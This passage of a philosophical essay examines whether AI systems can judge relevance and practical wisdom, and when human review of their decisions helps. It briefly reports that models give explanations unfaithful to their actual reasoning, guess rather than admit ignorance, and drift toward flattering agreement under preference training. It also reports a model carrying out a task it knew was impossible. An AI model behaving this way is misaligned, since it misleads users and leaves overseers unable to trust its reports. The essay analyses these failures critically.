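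### Why living things might be different

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that things began to matter with the first living cells. They hold that every organism, even a bacterium, has to pick out what bears on its goals from a world with no fixed list of features. They call this relevance realization. Water, for example, is syrupy to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that has to drill its way through it, but runny to a porpoise, so what is relevant about the water depends on the organism as well as the water.

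Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism's goals come from how it keeps itself in existence. A cell constantly makes its own parts, such as its membrane and enzymes, through processes that depend on one another. If these processes stop, the cell falls apart. This gives the cell a minimal standard of good and bad, because the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts. A machine has only the purposes people have given it, and they conclude that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't truly want anything.

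This account explains well why food matters to a bacterium, but it explains much less about the judgements Boden had in mind. A bacterium has its life at stake and still can't tell that two blackberry pickers may get distracted, so having a stake isn't enough to judge that kind of relevance. People also find many things relevant that have little to do with survival, such as whether a rhyme is too obvious. Jaeger and colleagues reply that more complex minds evolved as ways of realising relevance in more complex situations. People may have acquired the ability that way, but this doesn't show that it's the only way to acquire it.

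### Goals that belong to someone else

Suppose a solicitor has to carry out the will of a man she never met. He left his piano to "the niece who plays". She finds that one niece gave up the piano years ago and that another has just started lessons. Both facts are relevant because of what the man wanted. The solicitor may not care who gets the piano. She presumably cares about her fee and her reputation, which gives her a reason to do the work properly, but she can't work out from either which facts about the nieces to look for.

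The first premise of the argument therefore conflates two ideas. A fact can bear on a goal, meaning that ignoring it could lead to the wrong action, and it can matter to whoever is judging. The solicitor's case shows that someone can judge whether a fact bears on a goal without the fact mattering to them. A defender of the argument can answer that borrowed goals must come from somewhere, and that if nobody had ever cared about anything, there would be no wills to carry out. This seems right, but it requires only that somebody has a stake, as a user does when asking a language model how to get a car clean.

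A harder problem is that people state only a small part of what they want. The user wants a clean car, but also doesn't want to scratch it, miss a dentist's appointment or quarrel with a neighbour over the hose. An assistant with the same needs can often infer what the user wants from its own needs. A host who is cold will think of offering a guest a blanket without having read anything about guests. A system without needs has to learn about them from descriptions, so it is most likely to go wrong about needs that people find too obvious to mention. A body is therefore plausibly a useful source of this information, though other sources might replace it.

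### Whether a reward is something to lose

The arithmetic of one common training method suggests that rewarding a program for success doesn't give it a stake in succeeding. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the training program subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. If two of four attempts succeed and failures earn nothing, each success ends up with the same score whether it first earned one point or a hundred.

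| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average | Standard deviation | Score for success | Score for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +1 | −1 |
| −99 | −100 | −99.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

Training uses only the last two columns, so all three rows change the weights in the same way. It makes no difference whether a successful attempt gains one point, gains a hundred or loses 99, though a person would care a great deal. The training program uses the reward to determine which attempts to encourage, and nothing in the calculation corresponds to the model being well or badly off.

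Reward resembles natural selection more than it resembles hunger. Selection favoured animals that ate, but a hungry animal wants food and doesn't care how many descendants it has. Training could likewise leave a model with tendencies to pursue certain ends after the rewards have stopped. Whether these count as the model's own goals is disputed. Coming from outside doesn't disqualify them, because people's goals also came from evolution and upbringing. Jaeger and colleagues have a better objection, which is that an organism's goals serve to maintain the organism. A language model doesn't keep itself running by giving good advice.

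### People who cannot move or feel pain

Judging relevance does not seem to depend on being able to move around skilfully. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan was unable from birth to speak or control his limbs, and typed with a stick attached to his forehead. His autobiography won a major British literary prize in 1987. To write it, he had to judge which details of his life would mean something to a reader.

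Some people are born unable to feel pain. As children they often injure themselves badly, because nothing makes them pull their hands away from a hot stove. They can learn from other people that heat is dangerous, and an adult with the condition can check a bath with a thermometer. This learned caution is close to what critics mean by a copied judgement of relevance. It works, but it takes deliberate effort and can fail when the person meets a danger nobody has warned them about.

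Neither case refutes Jaeger and colleagues, since both Nolan and people without pain have living bodies that need food and can die. But the cases do show that a person can lack much of what Dreyfus listed as requirements and still know what matters. A critic who claims that *some* kind of body is necessary has to say which of its features are needed.

### Batteries, norns and metabolism

Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small battery-powered robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They moved around the floor and occasionally stopped what they were doing to recharge. When a tortoise's battery was low, the charging point was in some sense the most relevant thing in the room.

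Whether this amounts to a stake depends partly on how close the tortoise comes to being alive. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist, which is true of any program on a running computer. In the second, it has its own supply of energy and spends it on its activities, as the tortoises did. In the third, biological sense, it also uses energy to build and maintain its own body, which the tortoises did not do. Boden concluded that robots of this kind are embedded in the world, because they react to it directly, but don't have bodies in the full sense.

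Boden also considered simulated metabolism. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, players looked after small animals called norns, which had simulated hunger, hormones and immune systems based on 255 imaginary chemicals. Some players mourned when their norns died. Boden pointed out that a norn contained no actual glucose and neither enjoyed nor suffered its life. She added that words such as "eat" and "hungry" strictly belonged in quotation marks when applied to norns, but that "learn" did not, because norns really changed their behaviour in response to what happened to them.

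If judging relevance is like eating, a computer can only represent it, since a simulated meal feeds nobody. If it is like learning or adding, a computer that simulates it well enough is doing it, just as a simulated addition gives a real sum. The premise that relevance is a kind of mattering implies that judging it is like eating, but the solicitor's case suggests that judging at least one kind of relevance is like adding.

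Boden's paper is about life, and she thought the claim that a mind has to be alive needed a separate argument. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tries to show how thinking could be based in living activity, and experience in the thinking of creatures that metabolise. Even a complete account of that kind would explain only how minds arose on Earth, not whether they can arise in other ways. A proof that minds require life would not exclude all artificial minds either. Boden allowed that people might one day make a system that truly metabolises, perhaps from unfamiliar chemicals. Her third sense of metabolism excludes creatures that exist only inside a computer, and therefore language models.

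Having something at stake contributes little to behaviour by itself, as a variation on the tortoise shows. Two robots run the same program. If the first runs out of power, its owner recharges it and it carries on. If the second runs out, a device permanently wipes its memory. Only the second has anything like a life to lose, but both will make the same choices in the same situations. A defender can reply that in animals the danger of death isn't an added device, because it has shaped the whole nervous system over millions of years. If so, good judgement comes from that shaping, and training also shapes a system.

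### Whether any algorithm could do it

Jaeger and colleagues also make a more formal argument, based on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has specified all the possibilities in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can do this. They argue that an algorithm always operates within a small world, so somebody else has to turn each real problem into one it can handle.

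One reason they give is that the features that may turn out to be relevant don't form a definite set and have no property in common, so an algorithm has nothing definite to search. Another is an infinite regress. Before an algorithm can search for a solution, it has to choose what to search through, but that choice is also a problem with its own range of possibilities to settle, and so on. Shortcuts don't help, because the reasoner must already recognise what sort of situation it is in to know which shortcut to use.

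This explains well why Dennett's robot R2D1 never left its place outside the room. It applies less well to a trained network, which doesn't decide what to search through before it responds. Earlier training has already shaped its response, and this stops the regress in the same way that evolution and experience stop it for an animal. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that programmers still supply the frame in machine learning, if only indirectly. A language model can take in only certain tokens, but a fixed set of symbols can still express new ideas. People have used the 26 letters of English to write about countless things that nobody had thought of when the alphabet took shape.

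Jaeger and colleagues think relevance realization isn't an algorithm, mainly because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it finds all depend on one another. But programs can handle some mutual dependence. If *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2, each number depends on the other, and a program that starts with 0 for both and keeps applying the two formulas gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and continues to approach the solution, 2. The organism's case is harder because the possibilities change along the way. Something like this can also happen in a computer. Boden describes Tierra, a virtual world in which strings of code copied themselves with occasional changes. Some strings lost their copying instructions and became parasites that used their neighbours' instructions instead. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a programmer had still fixed Tierra's rules, but parasites could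 appear without being listed in those rules.

An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper assumes classical computation and ignores unconventional ways of processing information that might solve the problem of relevance. This objection would do little to defend today's language models, which are classical programs running on ordinary chips.

Functionalists object more broadly that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one by one with devices that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons had. She would still tell her friends to take the car to the car wash, and it would be hard to say which replacement had turned her judgements into mere copies. Jaeger doesn't accept that this is possible. In a later paper, discussed in the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes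 Jaeger*, he argues that people can't seamlessly swap their parts for machinery over time.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has raised a similar doubt about consciousness. According to The New World's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, he told a conference at Sussex in July 2026 that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are, and that living systems have "skin in the game". Another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, responded by asking whether all the differences between neurons and silicon matter. The same question applies to relevance. A neuron burns sugar, repairs its membrane and passes on signals. Everyone agrees that the signals contribute to a person's judgement, but a critic of functionalism has to show that burning sugar and repairing the membrane also contribute, beyond keeping the neuron alive.

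### What the argument predicts

Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can superficially mimic relevance realization, but think it will always miss something. If the mimicry could be as reliable as the original, their argument would have no practical consequences for anyone who wants good advice. Testing the argument requires specifying where the mimicry should fail.

They do make one claim about performance, that algorithms can't identify or solve problems that aren't coded in advance, "explicitly or implicitly", in the rules of their small world. On a natural reading of this claim, GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the goals and rules of unfamiliar games is evidence against it. A defender could say that the games are small worlds, or that the model's weights implicitly contained the solutions. But if any success can count as implicitly coded in advance, no result could contradict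 the claim.

The Dreyfus brothers' prediction about generalising is easier to check. If models go wrong because they lack bodies, they should have particular trouble with facts that people learn by using their bodies, such as how hard it is to carry a couch. Yet the models that Li and colleagues tested did much better on cases where something was too heavy to carry than on cases where an object had to be at the destination. Lifting seems the clearer example of a bodily matter, though a defender might say that bringing things along is one too. Claude Opus 4.7 also turned down far more of Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Having nothing at stake can't explain that difference, because neither model would have suffered from a wrong answer.

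A fairer test would separate the effect of having needs from the effect of reasoning well. Researchers could write everyday questions about people and matching questions about an invented creature that, say, sleeps under water and is injured by silence. The questions about the creature would include a full description of its needs. Human participants could use their own needs as a guide only for the questions about people. Suppose they scored 95% on those questions and 80% on the ones about the creature, while a model scored 80% on both. The human advantage would then seem to come from sharing the needs, as the work of Dreyfus and Wittgenstein suggests. If people scored 15 points higher than the model on both sets, they would simply be better at finding what is relevant. If the model matched them on both, needs would make no measurable difference.

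Another test would be to build a system with needs of its own. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind* extends the work of Jaeger and colleagues, and its abstract mentions consequences for "enactive AI", meaning artificial systems that make sense of the world by acting in it to maintain themselves. If such a system had the same training as an ordinary one but was better at noticing what its users left unsaid, that would be much stronger evidence that relevance depends on having something at stake than any language model failure so far.

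## Wisdom and judgement as distinct from intelligence

A person who has needs and notices everything relevant to a goal can still pursue a goal that isn't worth pursuing. Suppose a surgeon is about to replace a heart valve in a 90-year-old woman who would rather spend her last months at home. Doing the operation takes expertise, which is knowledge and skill in a particular field. Dealing with something unexpected during the operation takes intelligence, a more general ability to work out how to reach a goal. Asking whether to operate takes wisdom, which is good judgement about ends as well as means. Wisdom also includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

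### Practical wisdom and relevance

Aristotle called good judgement about how to act *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever one is aiming at, good or bad. A practically wise person has good aims and can also see what they call for in a particular case, which Aristotle thought general rules couldn't settle. Anyone can get angry, for example, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, at the right time and to the right degree.

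Practical wisdom therefore includes a sense of relevance, but it covers more than the tests of relevance described so far. Suppose a friend asks you to check the figures in her business plan, and one line shows that she will mortgage her parents' house. An intelligent adviser finds the mistake in the sales forecast, as she asked. A wise adviser also considers whether she should risk her parents' home, which she didn't ask about. In the car-wash question the goal is fixed and a model only has to find the facts that affect it, whereas the friend's adviser has to notice which goals are involved.

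Aristotle also observed that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom depends on experience of particular cases. Samuel Johnson, a psychologist who studies wisdom, similarly says in Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* that nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. Language models have learned from accounts of far more cases than anyone could live through. But their training seldom includes the results of their own advice about someone's marriage or career, because those results may take years to appear and hardly anyone records them.

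### Tasks that computers perhaps shouldn't have

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not leave some choices to computers, however capable computers become. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, which has the same title, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation and can in principle be programmed. Choosing depends on judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this distinction, a bank's program decides when it compares an applicant's income with a threshold, while a woman chooses when she forgives her brother's debt.

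Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that Weizenbaum was willing to grant that a robot might develop a sense of itself, and even to consider it a kind of animal. He still held that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans," including the work of judges and psychiatrists. He accepted that a computer could make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. He saw the computer as an outsider to human life, much as a traveller is an outsider to a foreign culture.

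The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a patient better than anyone in the patient's own community, and a computer may be very good at choosing antibiotics even though it never has an infection. Moor argued that people should find out how competent a computer is at any task by testing it.

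Moor's proposed test depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions, such as which horse to bet on, have clear standards, and if someone keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, as in marking an essay, there is no clear record of right and wrong answers, so we have to examine the reasons given for the decision. Moor thought a computer might one day support its legal decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and he saw no proof that people would have to reject those decisions.

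Moor's test worked well for MYCIN, the program that recommended antibiotics, because it could show the rules behind its advice. The test works less well for language models. Recent studies cited in *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that models often make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. A judge's written reasons can also be a rationalisation. Still, a superb theory of justice from a language model would be weaker evidence of competence than Moor expected, in the very cases where he relied most on reasons.

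Competence doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum's objection either, because the objection was partly moral. Someone who has an assistant write an apology may get a better apology, but the injured friend wanted the offender to think about what he had done. A defendant might similarly feel entitled to have another person consider what she did and take responsibility for the sentence. This seems a good reason to keep people in some roles, but fewer than Weizenbaum claimed, since a patient with meningitis, for example, mainly wants the right drug.

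Moor thought the only decisions computers should never make were what our basic goals and values are and which come first. He rejected a rule against giving computers decisions that people make more competently, since some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it would be worth accepting worse decisions. He also rejected a rule that people should keep every decision they want to make, because a computer's better diagnoses might save many lives.

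One of Moor's examples shows why his limit is hard to apply. A company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority. Moor uses this to show how people exaggerate what a computer has done. But the program's criterion also contains a value, that long service counts for more than, for example, having children to support. Somebody chose that criterion, whereas a system that learns its criteria from data may rank one value above another without anyone having chosen the ranking. A ban on computers deciding basic values would therefore have to cover many decisions that look purely technical.

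### Doctors, nannies and companions

Boden shared some of Weizenbaum's concern. She complained that AI had neglected emotional and social intelligence, "never mind wisdom". *AI hype prompts awareness of human side* (O'Connell, 2017) reports a talk in Dublin in which she imagined a robot nanny watching *Bambi* with a child who becomes distraught when Bambi's mother is shot. The robot might say that it is only a story, but Boden held that the words would be meaningless because there would be no understanding behind them.

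A language model today could probably say something more comforting, and could adapt it to a child whose own mother was ill, so the example now looks wrong as a prediction about what a robot could say. Boden's remaining objection is that nobody would be comforting the child. How much this matters may depend on the child's age and on who else is at home, but not on the quality of the words.

She made this objection more directly in a University of Sussex interview, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018). She had no problem with a robot that plays music to an old person, but said that a robot companion meant for emotionally sensible conversations would be "a terrible betrayal of someone's human dignity". She answered the objection that the person might otherwise be alone by saying that this was terrible too, but no worse. Many lonely people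 might disagree, and their opinion should count for a good deal, since it is their dignity. Her argument is stronger against a care home that buys robots to employ fewer carers, because the robots then help cause the loneliness.

Boden thought experienced doctors could offer human wisdom to patients deciding on a treatment, who often need advice about what their lives will be like afterwards. She also worried that young professionals who relied on AI would not get the training to deal with intractable problems. If Aristotle was right that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular cases, a junior doctor who hands the routine cases to a machine may never acquire the judgement needed for the difficult ones. This argument would apply even if the machine's advice on routine cases were perfect.

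### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held a chair in AI and the human at the University of Toronto, distinguished reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a distinction similar to Weizenbaum's. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he described reckoning as the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, and judgement as deliberative thought that is dispassionate but also grounded in ethical commitment and appropriate to the situation. He counted both symbolic AI and neural networks as reckoning.

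The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the book at length in a tribute to Smith, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Its argument can be put in four steps:

1. To judge, a system must take its thoughts to be about a world that may differ from them.
2. It must therefore distinguish how things seem from how they are, and care about the difference.
3. It can care only if being right or wrong matters to the system itself.
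4. Present systems represent the world in ways that matter to their users, and nothing matters to the systems.

It follows that they only reckon. To illustrate the second step, suppose a weather program's thermometer breaks and reads 70 °C in Oslo. The program forecasts a heatwave. A forecaster looks out of the window, because she wants to know about the weather and the reading is only a means of finding out.

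Programmers can add a check that rejects impossible readings, and many do. Smith could answer that the check only compares one representation with another. But the forecaster also has only what she sees and remembers. Unlike the check, she can keep looking for new ways to check and drop those that fail. AI agents now do some of this when they run their code, read the error message and try again. The first two steps therefore describe present systems less well, and the argument depends mainly on the third, that caring requires something to matter to the system. The solicitor with the dead man's piano shows that someone can judge well on behalf of a person whose wishes don't matter to her, although she does have other things at stake.

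In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. Smith himself described it as a standard to which human thinking should aspire. A magistrate who hears 40 cases in a morning may not reach it in any of them. If we compare the machine's performance with the best that people can do, the machine will look worse even where it would make fewer mistakes than the magistrate. The fair comparison is between the decisions each would actually make.

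Smith feared that AI would lead people to rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect less of human thought. Weizenbaum had a similar worry. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that computers had only amplified existing pressures towards a more mechanistic image of humanity.

A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's tribute thinks the first fear has already come true, and mentions court filings that cite cases invented by AI. These filings are a real failure, but an odd example of the distinction between reckoning and judgement, because checking whether a case exists takes a database search, which is reckoning. The lawyers who filed the papers had the capacity for judgement and didn't use it. A better example would be a program that recommends settling a lawsuit because the expected payment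 is higher, when the client is suing to clear her name.

Mitchell writes that no approach to AI has yet begun to deal with what building judgement would involve. She and Johnson also helped write a proposal for building wisdom into machines. The two positions are compatible because wisdom in the proposal's sense doesn't require the machine to care, as Smith's judgement does.

### Wisdom as the management of strategies

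Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its use in solving intractable problems, where analysis can't produce the best answer. A person may have to choose between values that have no common scale, such as a career and a friendship. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may be unlike anything in the person's experience. Some choices, such as having a child, change what the person will want afterwards.

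People deal with such problems using what the proposal calls object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. A wise person therefore also needs metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to get the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

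One of the proposal's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. To extend the example, suppose the patient rates his chest pain at two out of ten. Daphne enters this into a risk score, which gives a 1% chance of a heart attack within a month. The hospital sends patients home if the figure is below 2%, but his other symptoms form a pattern she doesn't recognise.

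| Metacognitive strategy | What Daphne does |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms, so her usual methods may not apply |
| Perspective seeking | Asks the colleague, who says that this patient always plays down his pain |
| Context adaptability | Checks that this was also true of his earlier heart trouble, and not only of a bad knee |
| Epistemic deference | Accepts the colleague's view over her own first impression |

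Daphne then enters a pain rating of seven, the score rises to 6%, and she keeps the patient in hospital. The calculation was correct both times. She would have sent him home if she had simply trusted her own judgement or followed the first score. Metacognition allowed her to recognise that something was missing and where she might find it, although it didn't supply the decisive fact.

This helps with relevance but doesn't fully explain it. Daphne also doesn't know the patient's shoe size or his opinion of the hospital food, but she doesn't ask about them, because something has already directed her towards the gaps that matter. Explaining context adaptability, the ability to identify features that make one situation comparable to another, is nearly the same problem as explaining relevance. If choosing the right metacognitive strategy required a further strategy, the regress that Jaeger and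 colleagues described would begin again. Johnson and colleagues suspect that evolution built these abilities into the human brain. A model would have to get them from its training or its design.

A further difficulty is that the same reasoning can serve bad ends. Another of the proposal's examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what went wrong. This is sensible planning, but it would be just as sensible if the candidate were a crook. A confidence trickster also benefits from knowing what he doesn't know and seeing his victim's point of view. Aristotle would have called this cleverness rather than wisdom. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most theories of wisdom include concern for others, and suggest that pursuing the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish person. They add in the article's 2024 preprint that people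 who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative. But these people usually have ordinary human sympathies too, and nobody knows whether the link would hold without them.

Johnson and colleagues argue that standard training is a poor way to build such a system because it scores a model's output and ignores the reasoning behind it. They suggest having the model state its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. A model that sent Daphne's patient for tests because it always recommends tests would then get no reward. However, if models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers, this training might teach a model to name the right strategy without using it. The researchers also consider that no amount of training may be enough, because a language model produces one token at a time without feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones. This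 obstacle is weaker than it sounds, since a model can reconsider its reasoning in writing.

### Whether models know what they don't know

Intellectual humility is the easiest part of wisdom to measure, because researchers can compare a model's confidence with its results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions to which it assigns 70% confidence. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a well-calibrated model's confidence may not show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 85% to 80 answers, 68 of which are right, and 10% to the other 20, two of which are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A user with time to check 20 answers will find about six of the first model's 30 mistakes by picking at random, but 18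 of the second model's by picking the answers with low confidence.

The evidence reviewed by Johnson and colleagues is mixed. Language models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step was in the right direction. They also do well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" can lead it to mention errors and biases it had left out, so it sometimes has the information it needs to doubt its answer but doesn't use it unless prompted. The review gives no error rates, and some of the studies it cites are several years old, so it is a poor guide to how often the best current models fail.

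Scoring may be part of why models guess instead of admitting ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training under this rule rewards guessing. If the test also deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and saying "I don't know" scores better.

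Some of the 2026 experiments on common sense also bear on metacognition. In the terms of the wisdom proposal, GLM-5.1's monitoring worked but its control failed when it recognised that a task was impossible and carried it out anyway. Li and colleagues' instructions to be more careful hardly ever made a model better at telling when caution was needed, and a model that becomes more cautious about everything may sound humbler without being wiser.

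### Agreement and advice that sounds wise

An adviser also has to be willing to disagree. Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks test this only indirectly. Even the best model often failed to decline them, but a model that goes along with such a request may be deferring to the user or just responding to the numbers.

Training on people's preferences can make the problem worse. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel to one that points out the user's share of the blame. By the formula for human feedback given earlier, the scoring network learns to score the agreeable reply about 0.4 points higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) is about 0.6. Training then makes agreeable replies more probable, even though 40% of raters preferred the honest one. Whether this happens in a particular model depends on what its raters preferred and what other training it received.

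High ratings are therefore weak evidence of wisdom, and flattery isn't the only reason. Psychologists measure wise reasoning by asking people to reflect on a social conflict and having raters score the reflections for qualities such as humility and attention to other viewpoints. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from the same method for AI, with new scenarios that can't have been in the models' training data. The method works fairly well for people because few of them can write convincingly from a viewpoint they haven't considered. Language models, however, have learned from a vast amount of considerate prose, so a model can raise its score by writing "there may be another side to this" in every reply, whether or not there is one.

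One of the proposal's examples suggests a better test. Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she advises them to compromise because their relationship matters more in the long run. She would reconsider if she found that one child was taking advantage of the other. Researchers could give a model both versions of the story, as Li and colleagues did with everyday errands. If the model recommends compromise in both, raters who see only one version may score its advice highly each time because it is kind and balanced. Researchers would have to compare the two answers to see that the model failed to account for a fact that should have changed its advice.

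Such pairs work only where sensible people agree that the added fact matters, which leaves out many of the hardest dilemmas. They also can't show how advice turns out. In their preprint, Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace watching how a system behaves in the world, and conclude that people should introduce such systems slowly.

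## Whether human review makes up for what machines miss

A cautious way to introduce an AI system is to have a person check its output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. One argument for it starts from the claim that machines are poor judges of relevance:

1. AI systems sometimes miss facts that should change a decision.
2. A person who looks at the same case will notice some of these facts.
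3. The person can change the decision.
4. Therefore, human review makes decisions better.

The car-wash and kiwi errors support the first premise, although the strongest models now make fewer of them. Only studies of people at work can test the second. An organisation can make the third true by giving reviewers the authority to overrule the system. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. The argument also needs the premise that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

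### The professor's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that only a person would take into account. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's age and habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because they are so rare that the data used to build it contained none. Any sensible person will disregard the formula and predict that the professor will stay at home, without needing statistics on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema.

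Meehl warned that people overrule formulas too often because they see exceptions, or "broken legs," where there are none. For example, a psychologist may decide that a formula doesn't apply to a patient because of his unusual childhood, when its prediction would have been right.

Meehl's book quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Something else about him may make his chance higher or lower. That is true, but someone who knows nothing else about these delinquents will be right most often by predicting that each of them will reoffend. Knowing more about them improves on that prediction only if the person can tell which of the extra facts matter.

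Clinicians often couldn't make up for what statistical methods missed. By 1954, about 20 studies had compared the two, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one. The clinicians always had the information that went into the formula, and some had more. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinicians. These studies mostly compared a person's predictions with a formula's. A reviewer has an easier job, because they can see the formula's answer and leave it alone unless they have a good reason to change it.

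### Counting corrected and spoiled decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer then overrides 100 of the 1,000. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer. If 40 overrides correct errors and 60 spoil right answers, the number of right decisions falls to 900 + 40 − 60 = 880. The reviewer can point to 40 corrected mistakes, but the system would have made 20 fewer errors alone.

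If a reviewer makes *o* overrides and a share *q* of them fall on errors, the number of right decisions changes by:

*o* × (2*q* − 1)

This is positive only if *q* is more than one half. Someone who overrode decisions at random would hit an error 10% of the time, so the reviewer in the example did four times as well as chance and still made the results worse.

Review also gets harder to justify as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers that the reviewer might wrongly override. The table shows the results for three systems checked by the same reviewer, who overrides 80% of errors and 5% of right answers.

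| Right before review, out of 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 40 | 920 |
| 900 | 80 | 45 | 935 |
| 980 | 16 | 49 | 947 |

The reviewer raises the number of right decisions by 120 for the weakest system and lowers it by 33 for the strongest. An organisation that found review useful with last year's model therefore has to check whether it still helps with this year's.

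The threshold of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose that sending home a patient who is having a heart attack does nine times as much harm as keeping a healthy patient in hospital overnight. A doctor who overrides the system to keep patients in then does more good than harm if more than one in ten of them is having a heart attack. This difference in harm can justify many overrides that keep patients in hospital, but not overrides that send them home.

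### A model that treated asthma as good news

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s research project in the United States that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of patients, a neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a visible weight.

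Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

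The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew of ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received extra care, and the network may have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers decided to use only models they could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

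Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each fact, such as age or temperature, and for ten pairs of facts. A doctor can inspect each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the reason was again earlier or more aggressive care.

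This is good evidence that people can notice a decisive fact that a statistical system lacks. The data didn't include the treatment each patient received, but people who knew how hospitals treat asthma could work out why the rule was wrong. But they found the fault by reading a rule that applied to all patients, not by reviewing patients one at a time. A doctor who saw a low score for a 30-year-old with asthma might have thought her age explained it. Changing the rule also protects every later patient, whereas a reviewer has to catch the same error each time. Nobody can yet read a large language model's weights like this, so its users depend more on testing it and checking its answers.

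### Call screeners with a faulty score

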